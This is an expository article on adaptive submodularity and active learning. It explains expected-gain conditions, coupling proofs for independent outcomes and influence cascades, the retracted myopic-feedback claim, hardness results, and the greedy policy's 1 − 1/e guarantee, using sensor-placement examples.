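# Adaptive submodularity and decision-theoretic active learning: choosing labels and tests one at a time

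## Background: paying for observations one at a time

Adaptive submodularity is a mathematical condition on problems in which someone pays for observations one at a time and sees each result before choosing the next. Roughly, it requires that an observation be worth less the more one already knows. Golovin and Krause (2010) introduced the condition in *Adaptive Submodularity* and proved that, where it holds, always choosing the observation with the largest expected immediate gain comes close to the best possible plan. Decision-theoretic active learning, a slightly older approach to some of the same problems, values each observation by the cost it is expected to save later, minus the cost of obtaining it. This net saving does not always shrink as one learns more, so the guarantee may not apply to it.

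Suppose a company has several thousand recorded voice messages and wants software that sorts them into categories. *Selective Supervision* (Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu, 2007) starts from this case. The software learns from labelled examples, and a person has to listen to a message to label it. If the listener charges per message, the company has to decide which message to pay for first and, once that label comes back, which to pay for next.

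Labeling data can take a long time. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that marking up speech word by word takes ten times as long as the recording, and marking individual sounds takes 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech. Choosing carefully which examples to label can save some of that work. Settles trained a classifier to tell baseball posts from hockey posts in a collection of 2,000 newsgroup documents. After 30 labels, its accuracy was 81% when the posts to label were those with the least certain predictions, and 73% when they were chosen at random. The saving varies a great deal from task to task, and this was one easy task.

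Medical diagnosis has the same form. A doctor has several hypotheses about a patient, and each test rules some of them out but costs money or causes discomfort. Placing sensors in a building also has this form if the engineer installs them one at a time and learns whether each one works before choosing the next location. Although the same definitions cover both active learning and diagnosis, *Breaking Boundaries* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2009) distinguishes active learning, which gathers facts about training cases to build a better model, from diagnosis, which uses a fixed model to choose observations about the one case at hand.

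### Tests, outcomes and policies

A test, written e, is anything one can choose to observe at a cost, such as the label of one message, a blood test or a sensor reading. E is the set of all available tests. An outcome is the result of a test. A realization, written φ, is a complete assignment of outcomes to all tests, including those never carried out, so φ(e) is the outcome that e has or would have. The true realization is unknown at the start, but there is a prior probability distribution p(φ) over the possible realizations. The observations so far, written ψ, are the tests already carried out together with their outcomes. Removing every realization that conflicts with ψ and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 gives the updated distribution p(φ|ψ).

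This setup assumes that the prior is known and correct. It also assumes that a test reveals an outcome without changing anything, so a treatment that alters the patient's condition does not count as a test.

A policy, written π, is a rule that uses the observations so far to pick the next test or stop. Suppose three messages last 10, 30 and 90 seconds, and every message at or above some unknown length is a business call while every shorter one is personal. Only four of the eight ways to label the messages fit such a cut-off, and the prior gives each of the four a probability of 1/4. A sensible policy requests the label of the 30-second message first. If that label is "business", the 90-second message must be business too, so the policy requests the label of the 10-second message next. If it is "personal", the policy requests the label of the 90-second message instead. In both cases, it stops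 after the second label.

As a decision tree, this policy has the 30-second message at the root and a branch for each of its two outcomes. Each branch leads to one more test, and the tree has four leaves below those tests, one for each realization. Two labels are always enough to classify all three messages. The advantage grows quickly with the number of messages. For 1,023 messages with 1,024 equally likely cut-offs, the same halving takes ten labels, while working up from the shortest message until the first business call takes about 512 on average. Golovin and Krause use thresholds of this kind to illustrate how much choosing adaptively can help.

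### Three things one might want

Let f(A, φ) be the value of carrying out the set of tests A when the realization is φ. For sensors, this could be the floor area that the working ones cover. Write A(π, φ) for the tests that policy π carries out under φ, and Φ for a random realization from the prior. The average value of a policy is f_avg(π) = 𝔼[f(A(π, Φ), Φ)], where 𝔼 denotes expectation. Golovin and Krause pose three problems in these terms.

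With a fixed budget of k tests, the goal is to find the policy π with the largest value f_avg(π) among those that never run more than k tests.

A doctor who has to settle a diagnosis before starting treatment instead wants to reach a goal value Q with as few tests as possible. The best policy is then the one with the smallest expected number of tests, 𝔼[|A(π, Φ)|], among those with f(A(π, φ), φ) ≥ Q for every φ. A cautious planner may prefer to minimize the worst-case number of tests.

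When partial results are useful straight away, the order of tests matters. The goal is then to minimize the value forgone over time, which is the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of 𝔼[f(E, Φ)] − f_avg(π_[t]), where π_[t] is the policy π cut off after t tests. For example, suppose two plans both reach the full value of 10 in three tests. If the gains arrive as 6, 3 and 1, the shortfalls are 10, 4, 1 and 0, which total 15. In the reverse order, the shortfalls are 10, 9, 6 and 0, which total 25.

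When tests have different prices, the sum of their prices c(e) replaces the number of tests, and the three problems are otherwise unchanged.

### Why nobody computes the best plan

A policy must specify what to do after every possible sequence of results, so the number of possible policies grows quickly. With 20 two-outcome tests and a budget of five, there are about 10^38 different decision trees. Working backwards from the final step takes much less computation than listing every tree, but it still requires considering every possible state of the observations. Each test may be untried, positive or negative, so 20 tests give 3^20 states, about 3.5 billion, and each additional test triples the number.

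Planning is hard even when all outcomes are known in advance. The budgeted problem then becomes picking the best set of k elements, which is NP-hard for most interesting functions f, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Even finding a policy close to the best one is hard in general. Golovin and Krause show that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast algorithm for any of the three problems can guarantee to come within a factor of roughly n of the best policy, where n is the number of tests. In their hard cases, the outcomes of certain groups of tests jointly encode the location of a treasure, so the outcomes in a group are very useful together but almost useless individually. Any useful guarantee therefore needs a condition that excludes such cases, and the model for that condition comes from the simpler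 theory of choosing sets.

### Diminishing returns for sets

Suppose a building has twelve rooms and three possible sensors that never fail. Sensor X covers rooms 1 to 6, sensor Y covers rooms 7 to 12, and sensor Z covers rooms 4 to 10. On its own, X adds six rooms. Once Z is in place, X adds only three, because Z already covers rooms 4, 5 and 6.

A set function f is submodular if adding an element to a set never increases f by more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. That is, f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B) whenever A ⊆ B and e lies outside B. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists two further properties that the standard theorem requires. The function must be monotone, so that adding an element never lowers its value, and normalized, so that the empty set has value zero. The number of covered rooms is submodular,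 monotone and normalized.

The greedy algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the element that raises the value most. With two sensors to place, it chooses Z, which covers seven rooms, and then X, which adds three more, for a total of ten. The best pair, X and Y, covers all twelve. Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that, for a normalized, monotone, submodular function, the greedy set of k elements has at least a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best possible value for k elements. That fraction is 75% for two elements and about 70% for three, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as k grows. As Golovin and Krause recount, Feige showed in 1998 that no fast algorithm can guarantee a better constant unless P = NP, even for coverage problems like this one.

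Wolsey (1982), in *An analysis of the greedy algorithm for the submodular set covering problem*, studied how to reach a goal at the least cost. If f takes only whole-number values, the greedy algorithm uses at most 1 + ln M times as many elements as the smallest set that reaches the goal, where M is the largest value of any single element. To cover all twelve rooms, it uses three sensors where two would do. Here M is 7, so the bound is a factor of 2.95, or at most five sensors, which is rather loose. algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey’s generalization* gives the version with prices, where the algorithm adds the element with the largest gain per unit of cost, and notes that Wolsey's bounds for functions with fractional values are less satisfactory. Greedy choice is optimal for some problems, such as connecting a network with the cheapest set of links.

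These results are still used. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a greedy rule for choosing which preference queries to have labelled when training a model towards several objectives at once, and applies the 1978 theorem to it. The paper cautions that the function being optimized measures how well the chosen queries cover the directions in which training would move the model, and that near-optimal coverage does not guarantee that the trained model generalizes. Every guarantee of this type is similarly limited to the function being optimized.

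Both theorems are about sets. They extend to uncertain outcomes if the whole selection is fixed in advance, because an average of submodular functions is also submodular. An engineer who must choose all the sensor locations before learning which sensors fail can therefore use the greedy algorithm with the 1978 guarantee. The guarantee does not automatically carry over when each result is seen before the next test is chosen. The natural greedy algorithm for this setting picks the test e with the largest expected gain, written Δ(e|ψ), which is the average increase in f from carrying out e given the observations ψ so far. But each new result changes the probabilities as well as the set, and can raise the expected gain of a remaining test.

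### Labels, hypotheses and the worth of knowing

The voice-message example is a case of pool-based active learning, in which the learner starts with a large collection of unlabelled examples and chooses which to have labelled. In one strict version, the learner keeps requesting labels until the ones it has imply all the others. It then has a fully labelled random sample after requesting only some of the labels, and Golovin and Krause point out that the ordinary statistical bounds on error still apply.

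The version space is the set of hypotheses consistent with all observations so far, and it shrinks as labels come in. In the example of the three messages, it contains four cut-offs at first, two after one label, and one after two labels. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* contrasts the intuition of shrinking the set of candidate classifiers as fast as possible with that of exploiting natural clusters in the data. The theory of adaptive submodularity mostly follows the first intuition.

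Sometimes the goal is to choose a good action rather than to identify the true hypothesis. A doctor may stop testing with two diseases still possible if both call for the same drug. The value of information is the expected improvement in the result of a later decision from making an observation first. It is net of the observation's cost only where stated. Howard set out the idea in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). In his example, a company bids for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anything between 0 and 2. With no further information, the best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost in advance would raise that to 28/96, and knowing the rival bid would raise it to 54/96, so the two pieces of information are worth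 1/96 and 27/96. The rival bid is worth much more because the company can respond by bidding just below it or staying out. The company should pay no more than these amounts for an imperfect study of the corresponding quantity.

Knowing both the company's own cost and the rival bid raises the expected profit to 56/96. This gain of 29/96 is more than the sum of the two separate gains, because knowing the cost is worth 1/96 by itself but 2/96 to someone who already knows the rival bid. Returns here increase rather than diminish, even though the two unknowns are independent and the problem is not contrived.

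Howard's problem departs only slightly from submodularity. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) describes a measure of such departures, Das and Kempe's submodularity ratio. It is the smallest value, over all groups of additions, of the sum of their separate gains divided by their joint gain. Submodular functions have a ratio of 1. In Howard's problem the ratio is 28/29, and the greedy guarantee for sets chosen in advance weakens only from 63% to about 62%. But the ratio can be zero, as when a diagnosis depends on whether two yes-or-no measurements agree and all four combinations are equally likely. Either measurement alone is useless, but the two together determine the diagnosis. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) raises the same difficulty for software that chooses measurements by the information each is expected to add. The adaptive guarantee does not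 cover features that are informative only jointly.

A buyer who evaluates one observation at a time would buy neither measurement and would stop. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this risk: it can stop even when a set of further labels would have lowered the total cost. Planning several steps ahead would avoid the error, but it requires the extra computation that made short-sighted rules attractive. This raises the question of when it is safe to look only one test ahead.

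## The condition that expected gains never rise

Adaptive submodularity requires that a test's expected gain never rise, whatever earlier tests reveal. This condition makes it safe to look only one test ahead.

### Expected gain and the two definitions

Write dom(ψ) for the set of tests whose outcomes appear in the observations ψ. The expected gain of a further test e is

Δ(e|ψ) = 𝔼[ f(dom(ψ) ∪ {e}, Φ) − f(dom(ψ), Φ) | Φ ∼ ψ ],

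where Φ ∼ ψ means that the random realization Φ agrees with every outcome in ψ. To compute it, take each realization that is still possible, work out how much e would add to the value there, and average these amounts using the updated probabilities p(φ|ψ).

In the twelve-room building, each sensor now works with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Sensor X covers rooms 1 to 6 if it works, so its expected gain at the start is 3 rooms. If the engineer first installs sensor Z, which covers rooms 4 to 10, and finds that it works, X can add only rooms 1 to 3, and its expected gain falls to 1.5. If the engineer finds that Z is broken, the expected gain of X stays at 3.

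An objective f is adaptive monotone with respect to a prior p if Δ(e|ψ) ≥ 0 for every test e and every ψ that has positive probability. It is adaptive submodular with respect to p if

Δ(e|ψ) ≥ Δ(e|ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the observations in ψ, and perhaps more, and e is not yet among the tests in ψ′. The inequality has to hold for every set of further observations that could occur, however unlikely, and not just on average over them. In terms of a decision tree, pick any node and the test e that the policy carries out there. The expected gain of e at that node must be no larger than it would have been at any earlier node on the same path. When every outcome is certain from the start, observations carry no information and the condition becomes ordinary submodularity.

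Golovin and Krause originally stated the condition in terms of whole policies. Their 2010 definition compares running a policy's tests at some late step with running them at an earlier step, where they are chosen at random with the probabilities that the policy would have given them from that point. The tests must gain at least as much on average in the earlier position. They showed that this is equivalent to the inequality between expected gains, which is much easier to check, and adopted the inequality as the definition in their 2011 journal article. Adaptive monotonicity also has a policy version, which requires that running another policy first and then starting the original one afresh never lowers the average value.

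### Why the prior is part of the condition

The set of completed tests grows between Δ(e|ψ) and Δ(e|ψ′), and the probabilities of the realizations shift. Ordinary submodularity accounts only for the larger set, so a remaining test's expected gain can still rise if an observation makes its good outcomes more likely.

Suppose that every test has outcome 0 or 1 and that the objective counts the 1s seen so far. For any fixed realization, each test adds its own outcome regardless of which other tests have been run, so the objective is submodular. If the outcomes are independent fair coin flips, every remaining test always has an expected gain of 1/2, and the condition holds. Now suppose instead that the outcomes are all 1 with probability 1/2 and all 0 otherwise. Each test again has an expected gain of 1/2 at the start, but once a 1 appears, the expected gain of every remaining test rises to 1.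 Golovin and Krause use this case to show that submodularity for every fixed realization does not guarantee the condition.

The same thing can happen with sensors. If X and Y share a power supply that works with probability 1/2, the expected gain of Y rises from 3 rooms to 6 when the engineer sees X working.

An objective can be adaptive submodular without being submodular for every fixed realization, as *Beyond Pointwise Submodularity* (2021) notes. Suppose each of two tests reveals an independent fair coin flip. Either test alone is worth 1, and the pair is worth 3 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. After one test, the other adds 2 or 0 with equal probability. Its expected gain is therefore 1, the same as at the start, so the objective is adaptive submodular. But in a realization where the coins match, submodularity fails because the second test adds 2 after the first but would add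 only 1 by itself.

An objective is therefore adaptive submodular only with respect to a particular prior. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025), for example, studies how to find out which variables in a system cause which others by intervening on one variable at a time. Existing data leave a finite set of possible causal graphs, and the objective is the number of graphs that the experiments eliminate. The paper proves that this objective is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular when the prior makes all the remaining graphs equally likely.

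An objective that counts eliminated candidates can violate the condition when the prior is uneven. Suppose four graphs remain, with probabilities 0.8, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, and one experiment separates the last graph from the other three. With probability 0.9 it eliminates one graph, and with probability 0.1 it eliminates three, for an average of 1.2. Suppose a different experiment has already ruled out the likeliest graph. The other three then have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the same experiment eliminates one graph or two with equal probability, so its expected gain has risen to 1.5. If each eliminated graph is weighted by its prior probability instead of counted as 1, the objective satisfies the condition for version spaces under any prior.

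### Independent outcomes

For a large class of problems, the condition follows from ordinary submodularity and independence. Suppose the value depends only on which tests the policy has run and their outcomes, so that f(A, φ) = f̂({(e, φ(e)) : e ∈ A}) for some function f̂ of sets of test–outcome pairs. In the building, the pair "X, working" covers six rooms, the pair "X, failed" covers none, and a third pair, "X, partly blocked", could cover three. Golovin and Krause prove that if f̂ is monotone and submodular, and the outcomes of different tests are independent under the prior, then f is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular. Earlier, in 2008, Asadpour and colleagues studied the case where each sensor either works perfectly or fails completely.

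The proof uses a coupling, which means generating two random realizations together so that each has the correct distribution by itself while the two are easy to compare. Let ψ be some observations and let ψ′ contain those and more. The proof goes as follows:

1. Draw a realization φ from p(φ|ψ), the distribution for someone who has seen only ψ.
2. Make a second realization φ′ by giving each test in ψ′ the outcome recorded there, and copying the outcomes of all other tests from φ. Because outcomes are independent, the additional observations in ψ′ say nothing about the other tests, so φ′ has exactly the distribution p(φ′|ψ′).
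3. Compare what a new test e adds in each. It has the same outcome o in φ and φ′, since step 2 copied it. It therefore adds f̂(ψ ∪ {(e, o)}) − f̂(ψ) in the first and f̂(ψ′ ∪ {(e, o)}) − f̂(ψ′) in the second. The second amount is no larger, because ψ is a subset of ψ′ and f̂ is submodular.
4. Average over all the pairs (φ, φ′). The averages are Δ(e|ψ) and Δ(e|ψ′), so Δ(e|ψ′) ≤ Δ(e|ψ).

In the sensor example, let ψ be empty and let ψ′ record that Z works. In pairs where X works, it adds six rooms in φ and three in φ′, and in pairs where it fails, it adds none in either. The average gains are 3 and 1.5, as before.

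Only step 2 uses independence. If X and Y share a power supply and ψ′ records that X works, copying Y's outcome from φ would sometimes produce an impossible realization, in which X works and Y does not, so φ′ would not have the right distribution.

The theorem also covers some problems where the readings are far from independent. Golovin and Krause consider a network of temperature sensors in a laboratory, any of which may fail to report. The objective is the reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, about the temperature at every location. Temperatures at nearby locations are strongly correlated, but the model treats them as jointly Gaussian, so the remaining uncertainty depends on which sensors report and not on the values they report. The objective is therefore affected only by whether each chosen sensor works, and the failures are independent. The underlying set function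 is submodular as long as the measurement errors of different sensors are independent given the true temperatures.

### Influence that spreads through a network

Coupling can also work when outcomes depend on each other. Suppose a company gives a new product to a few people, hoping they will persuade their friends to buy it. In the independent cascade model, the social network is a directed graph. The edge from person u to person v is live with a known probability p_uv, independently of the other edges, and otherwise dead. Everyone who adopts the product passes it on along every live edge from them, and nobody gives it up.

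A test here is giving the product to one person. Under what Golovin and Krause call full-adoption feedback, the company then sees the whole cascade, including whether each edge leaving each person reached is live or dead. The value can be the number of adopters or any other monotone submodular function f̂ of the set of adopters, so the company can prefer, for instance, reaching a fifth of each of five equally important groups over reaching everyone in one group.

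The outcomes in this problem are dependent, because giving the product to either of two people may reveal the same edges. Golovin and Krause therefore couple the edges instead of the outcomes. In both φ and φ′, the edges seen in ψ have the status recorded there. An edge seen only in ψ′ has its recorded status in φ′ but a fresh random status in φ. Every other edge has the same random status in both. Since the edges are independent, φ and φ′ again have the correct distributions.

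Let B be the set of people who have adopted before a new recipient v receives the product in φ, and let D be the set of people who then adopt because of v. Let B′ and D′ be the corresponding sets in φ′. It is enough to show that B lies inside B′ and that D′ lies inside D. If so, v brings in no more new adopters in φ′ than in φ and adds them to a set at least as large, so it adds no more value in φ′.

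Anyone in B is connected to an earlier recipient by a path of live edges. The company sees the whole cascade, so it saw every edge on that path. Those edges are therefore live in φ′ too, which means the person also belongs to B′.

For the new adopters, take any person w in D′. A path of edges that are all live in φ′ leads from v to w. Suppose one of these edges, from a to b, is dead in φ. Its status differs between the two realizations, so the company must have seen it in ψ′ but not in ψ. The company sees an edge only when the person at its start has adopted, so a had adopted before v received the product. But the rest of the path from a to w is live in φ′, so w had also adopted by then and cannot be a new adopter. This is a contradiction, so the whole path is live in φ, and w adopts in φ once v does. Since w is not in B′, which contains B, w is not in B either. So w belongs to D, which completes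 the proof.

### The claim that Golovin and Krause retracted

In practice, a company may see only whether a recipient's immediate friends adopt. Golovin and Krause called this case myopic feedback and claimed the same result for it in their 2010 paper. They left the case out of the 2011 journal article, and in a later revision they retracted the claim and gave a counterexample with three people.

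In the counterexample, the edge from u to v is certainly live, and the edge from v to w is live with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. The objective is the number of adopters. The company first gives the product to u and sees that v adopts it, but does not see whether the edge from v to w is live. Since w has very probably adopted already, giving the product to w has an expected gain of only ε. The company then gives the product to v, which adds no adopters but reveals whether the edge from v to w is live. If the edge is dead, the company knows that w has not adopted, and the expected gain from giving w the product rises from ε to 1, a hundredfold increase when ε = 0.01.

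With full-adoption feedback, the expected gain of w does not rise this way. The first cascade immediately reveals whether the edge from v to w is live, so the expected gain goes from 1 at the start to either 0 or 1 and then stays there. Under myopic feedback, the coupling proof fails at the step that requires B to lie inside B′, because w can belong to B in φ through an unobserved edge that may be dead in φ′.

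In their 2010 proof, Golovin and Krause accounted for the growing set but missed the change in the probabilities. They fixed a realization and correctly showed that a person brings in no more new adopters late than early. For example, in the three-person network, if the edge to w is dead, w adds exactly 1 both before and after the company learns this. But they then averaged both the early and late gains using the probabilities that apply after the later observations. They should have averaged the early gain using the earlier probabilities, under which a dead edge is unlikely.

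The greedy policy can still perform well when the condition fails. Golovin and Krause conjectured that it achieves a constant fraction of the best possible value with myopic feedback, and *Adaptive Influence Maximization with Myopic Feedback* (2019) later proved this. Changing the objective can also restore the condition. In *Adaptive Submodular Influence Maximization with Myopic Feedback* (2017), Salha, Tziortziotis and Vazirgiannis kept the restricted observations but used a variant of the cascade model and added up the number of adopters over time, instead of counting them only at the end. They proved that this new objective is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular. Their guarantee is for the total over time, which rewards early adoption, and does not carry over to the final number of adopters.

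### Tests that are useful only together

In the three-person network, an observation raises the gain of a test by revealing bad news about an earlier success. More often, gains rise because tests complement each other. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) studies software that acquires measurements one at a time, each at a cost, to predict an unknown quantity Y. A natural objective is the mutual information between Y and the measurements, which is the average reduction in the entropy of Y. The paper shows that this objective is not submodular in general, even when all the quantities are jointly Gaussian, and that adaptive submodularity fails for the same reason.

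In a simple Gaussian case, a thermometer has a large random error, and a second instrument measures only that error. The second instrument alone gives no information about the temperature, but together the two readings give it exactly. The paper also proves that mutual information is submodular if the measurements are independent once Y is fixed. The temperature network of Golovin and Krause meets this requirement, since Y there is the full set of true temperatures and each sensor has its own independent error. The thermometer case does not meet it, because both readings depend on the same error. However, the theorem applies to sets of measurements chosen in advance, and a surprising result can still make a later measurement more informative than it was at first.

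The most extreme complementary tests are in the treasure hunts that Golovin and Krause use for their hardness result. Suppose a treasure lies in one of 1,024 places, and finding it is worth 1. Twenty other tests each reveal one bit of two ten-bit strings. Writing a 1 in each position where the strings differ and a 0 where they match gives the treasure's location in binary. A policy that reads all twenty bits and then digs always finds the treasure in 21 tests. The greedy policy never reads a bit, because the expected gain from reading one is zero. It uses its 21 tests to dig in 21 places and finds the treasure about 2% of the time. The condition fails badly here, since the expected gain from digging in the right place rises from 1/1,024 to 1 once all the bits are known.

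A planner who looks far enough ahead would solve this version easily. To defeat every fast algorithm, Golovin and Krause add many more strings of this kind, which they call maps. Only one map is genuine, and the rest have nothing to do with the treasure. Another group of tests encodes a puzzle whose solution is the number of the genuine map. The puzzle is to compute the permanent of a large random matrix, reduced to a small number by taking remainders. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant except that every term has a plus sign, which makes it extremely hard to compute. Feige and Lund showed in 1997 that even guessing such remainders slightly better than chance would have drastic consequences for complexity theory.

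The puzzle and each map have n³ bits, so a policy with unlimited computing power needs 2n³ + 1 tests. It reads the puzzle, solves it, reads the right map and digs once. A fast algorithm can read the puzzle but cannot solve it. It can try a few maps, but it cannot tell which is genuine, and reading only a few bits of a map reveals nothing about the place it encodes. There are so many maps and places that guessing either almost always fails.

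The exact theorem is that, for any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm for any of the three planning problems can guarantee a policy within a factor of order |E|^(1−ε) of the best one, where |E| is the number of tests, unless PH = Σ₂^P. PH is the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes of problems that starts with P and NP and continues with problems of the form "is there an x such that for every y …", with more alternations between "there is" and "for every" at each level. The equation would mean that the hierarchy stops growing at its second level, which most complexity theorists do not believe. Assuming that it keeps growing past that level is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because the whole hierarchy would collapse to P if P = NP.

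A larger budget hardly helps. If the algorithm may use β times as many tests as the policy it competes with, the factor only shrinks to |E|^(1−ε)/β. The objective in these instances counts treasures found, so for any fixed realization the values of the tests add up. All the difficulty comes from what the tests reveal about each other. The theorem implies that no good method can work for every problem without the condition, but some of these problems, such as the network with myopic feedback, are not hard.

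### Operations that preserve the condition

Checking the inequality directly is laborious, so it helps to build new objectives from ones already known to satisfy it. Golovin and Krause list several operations for doing this.

If f₁ and f₂ are both adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular with respect to the same prior, so is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ for any nonnegative weights. This is because the expected gain of the sum is the weighted sum of the expected gains, neither of which can rise. A hospital could, for example, combine separate objectives for two diseases that share the same tests. Removing some of the available tests also preserves both properties, because it only reduces the number of inequalities that have to hold.

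The condition also holds for the problem that remains after some observations ψ. This problem has the prior p(φ|ψ) and the objective f(A ∪ dom(ψ), φ), where A is the set of additional tests. Its expected gains are also expected gains in the original problem, so they still cannot rise.

Golovin and Krause also list truncation, which replaces f by min(f, c) for some constant c. Truncating a monotone submodular set function preserves submodularity, but *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) shows that the adaptive version of this claim is false in general. The counterexample has three tests x, y and z. Test z always adds 1. Tests x and y each reveal a fair coin flip. Either one alone adds 1, and together they add 2 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. After one of x and y, the other adds 1 or subtracts 1 with equal probability, so its expected gain falls from 1 to 0. All other expected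 gains stay at 1, so the objective is adaptive submodular.

The condition fails when the value is capped at 1. After x, the value is already 1, and z has a gain of 0. If y then shows a different coin, the value drops to 0 and the gain of z rises to 1.

This matters because Golovin and Krause use capping to set a common goal when some realizations allow a higher value than others. Capping preserves the condition for independent outcomes and for fully observed cascades, because one can cap the underlying set function f̂ first, which leaves it monotone and submodular, and then apply the coupling proof. For other objectives, one has to check the inequality for the capped version directly.

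### Actions that change the world

The framework cannot handle actions that change the realization, whatever the objective. Removing the realizations that conflict with ψ is valid only while the outcomes in ψ still hold. If a drug changes a patient's blood, yesterday's blood test no longer rules out any result for today. The order of the actions also matters in such problems, but f(A, φ) cannot depend on their order because A is a set. The general model for these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which actions can change a hidden state as well as reveal it. Golovin and Krause point out that adaptive submodularity does not directly apply to it.

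The assumption that tests change nothing applies only to the part of the world that the prior describes. Giving someone a product changes who owns it, but the cascade model treats each edge as live or dead from the beginning. The realization records only the edges, and the objective tracks who has adopted. Likewise, intervening on a variable in a causal system disturbs the system but doesn't change the graph that the experimenter wants to find.

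## The greedy policy with a fixed number of tests

If an objective is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, looking one test ahead is enough to come within a constant factor of the best plan. Golovin and Krause proved that the greedy policy obtains, on average, at least 63% of the value of any policy with the same number of tests. With a budget of k tests, the greedy policy works as follows:

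1. Start with no observations, so that ψ is empty.
2. Compute the expected gain Δ(e|ψ) of every remaining test e.
3. Carry out the test with the largest expected gain.
4. Add the test and its outcome to ψ, and update the probabilities to p(φ|ψ).
5. Go back to step 2 until k tests are complete.

If the tests have different prices, the policy picks the one with the largest Δ(e|ψ)/c(e) in step 3.

Suppose the engineer in the twelve-room building can install two sensors, each of which works with probability 1/2. Sensors X (rooms 1 to 6) and Y (rooms 7 to 12) each have an expected gain of 3 rooms, and Z (rooms 4 to 10) has an expected gain of 3.5. The greedy policy therefore picks Z first. If Z works, the expected gains of X and Y fall to 1.5 and 1, so the policy picks X next. If Z fails, X and Y are still tied at 3, and we can assume the policy picks X. On average it covers 3.5 + ½ × 1.5 + ½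 × 3 = 5.75 rooms.

The best policy starts with X, then installs Y if X works and Z if X fails. It covers 3 + ½ × 3 + ½ × 3.5 = 6.25 rooms on average, so the greedy policy reaches 92% of the optimum here.

### The proof

Let π* be any policy that uses at most k tests, and let π_[i] be the greedy policy stopped after i tests. For the proof, suppose we run π_[i] and then run π* from the beginning, ignoring the observations from π_[i].

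1. Suppose the greedy policy has made the observations ψ. Whenever π* then carries out a new test e, the observations at that moment include everything in ψ, so by adaptive submodularity the expected gain of e is at most Δ(e|ψ). A test that the greedy policy has already carried out adds nothing. Since π* carries out at most k tests, it adds at most k times the largest Δ(e|ψ) on average.
2. The next greedy test has exactly this largest expected gain. Averaging over all possible ψ, the greedy policy's next step therefore gains at least 1/k of what π* would add after π_[i].
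3. By adaptive monotonicity, running π_[i] first cannot lower the average value of π*, so the two policies together are worth at least f_avg(π*). What π* adds is therefore at least the remaining distance d_i = f_avg(π*) − f_avg(π_[i]).
4. Each greedy step thus closes at least 1/k of the remaining distance, which means d_{i+1} ≤ (1 − 1/k)d_i. After k steps, the distance is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times its starting value, which is at most f_avg(π*) because f is never negative.

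The greedy policy therefore obtains at least a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best value, the same guarantee as for the greedy algorithm for sets. This is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2%, for k = 5 and 65.1% for k = 10. In the building, the distance to the best policy starts at 6.25 rooms and falls to 2.75 after one step and 0.5 after two. The proof guarantees only that the distance will be at most about 3.13 after one step and 1.56 after two.

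The same argument works when the greedy policy runs a different number of tests from the policy it is compared with. With ℓ tests, the greedy policy obtains more than a fraction 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) of the best value achievable with k tests. It obtains at least 86% of that value with twice as many tests, and at least 95% with three times as many.

The theorem guarantees only the greedy policy's average value, so an unlucky run can do worse. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, 2009) notes that a policy's realized gains can rise from one step to the next, even when outcomes are independent. If sensor Z fails and sensor X then works, for example, Z adds nothing and X adds six rooms. The proof uses expected gains because only those have to fall.

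Choosing a set is the special case in which every outcome is known in advance, so Feige's result still applies, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better constant unless P = NP. Nemhauser and Wolsey proved a similar limit without any assumption about P and NP. They showed that an algorithm that can learn about f only by evaluating it on sets needs, in general, exponentially many evaluations to guarantee a better constant.

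The theorem compares the greedy policy with the best policy that uses the same observations. *ReCAP* (2026) applies it to a system that queries imperfect predictors one at a time, each of which reports one feature, or concept, of a case. Here the best policy sees the same predictions, including the errors, and has no access to the true concepts. The paper also points out that the theorem compares the values reached after k queries and does not bound the number of queries needed to reach a given value.

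### Choosing a test that is almost the best

Finding the test with the largest expected gain can be computationally hard. An α-approximate greedy policy, with α ≥ 1, always picks a test whose expected gain is at least 1/α of the largest. Each step then closes at least 1/(αk) of the remaining distance instead of 1/k, and the guarantee for ℓ tests against k becomes 1 − e^(−ℓ/(αk)). When ℓ = k, the guarantee is about 60% for α = 1.1 and 39% for α = 2. With α = 2, doubling the number of tests restores the 63% guarantee of exact greedy selection. An incorrect prior has the same effect if it distorts every expected gain by a bounded factor.

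α can make a policy look worse than it is, because it penalizes running good tests in the wrong order. Suppose three tests always add 10, 5 and 1, and a policy runs only the second and then the first. Its total of 15 is the largest possible for two tests, but α is 2 because the policy started with a gain of 5 when 10 was available.

In *Adaptive Combinatorial Maximization*, Weitzman and Sabato (2024) replace α with the maximal gain ratio, which is the largest ratio between the expected gain of a test left over at the end and the expected gain of a test that the policy carried out. They prove that this ratio is never larger than α. In this example it is 1/5. Their theorem applies to policies that stop when every remaining gain is below a fixed threshold, which here could be 2. It guarantees 76% of the best value, while the bound with α = 2 guarantees 39%.

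The exact gains are often unavailable, so the planner estimates the gain of each test e by drawing N realizations from p(φ|ψ) and averaging how much e would add in each. If the test it picks always has an expected gain within ε of the largest, the value after ℓ tests is at least (1 − e^(−ℓ/k)) f_avg(π*) − ℓε, because each of the ℓ steps loses at most ε.

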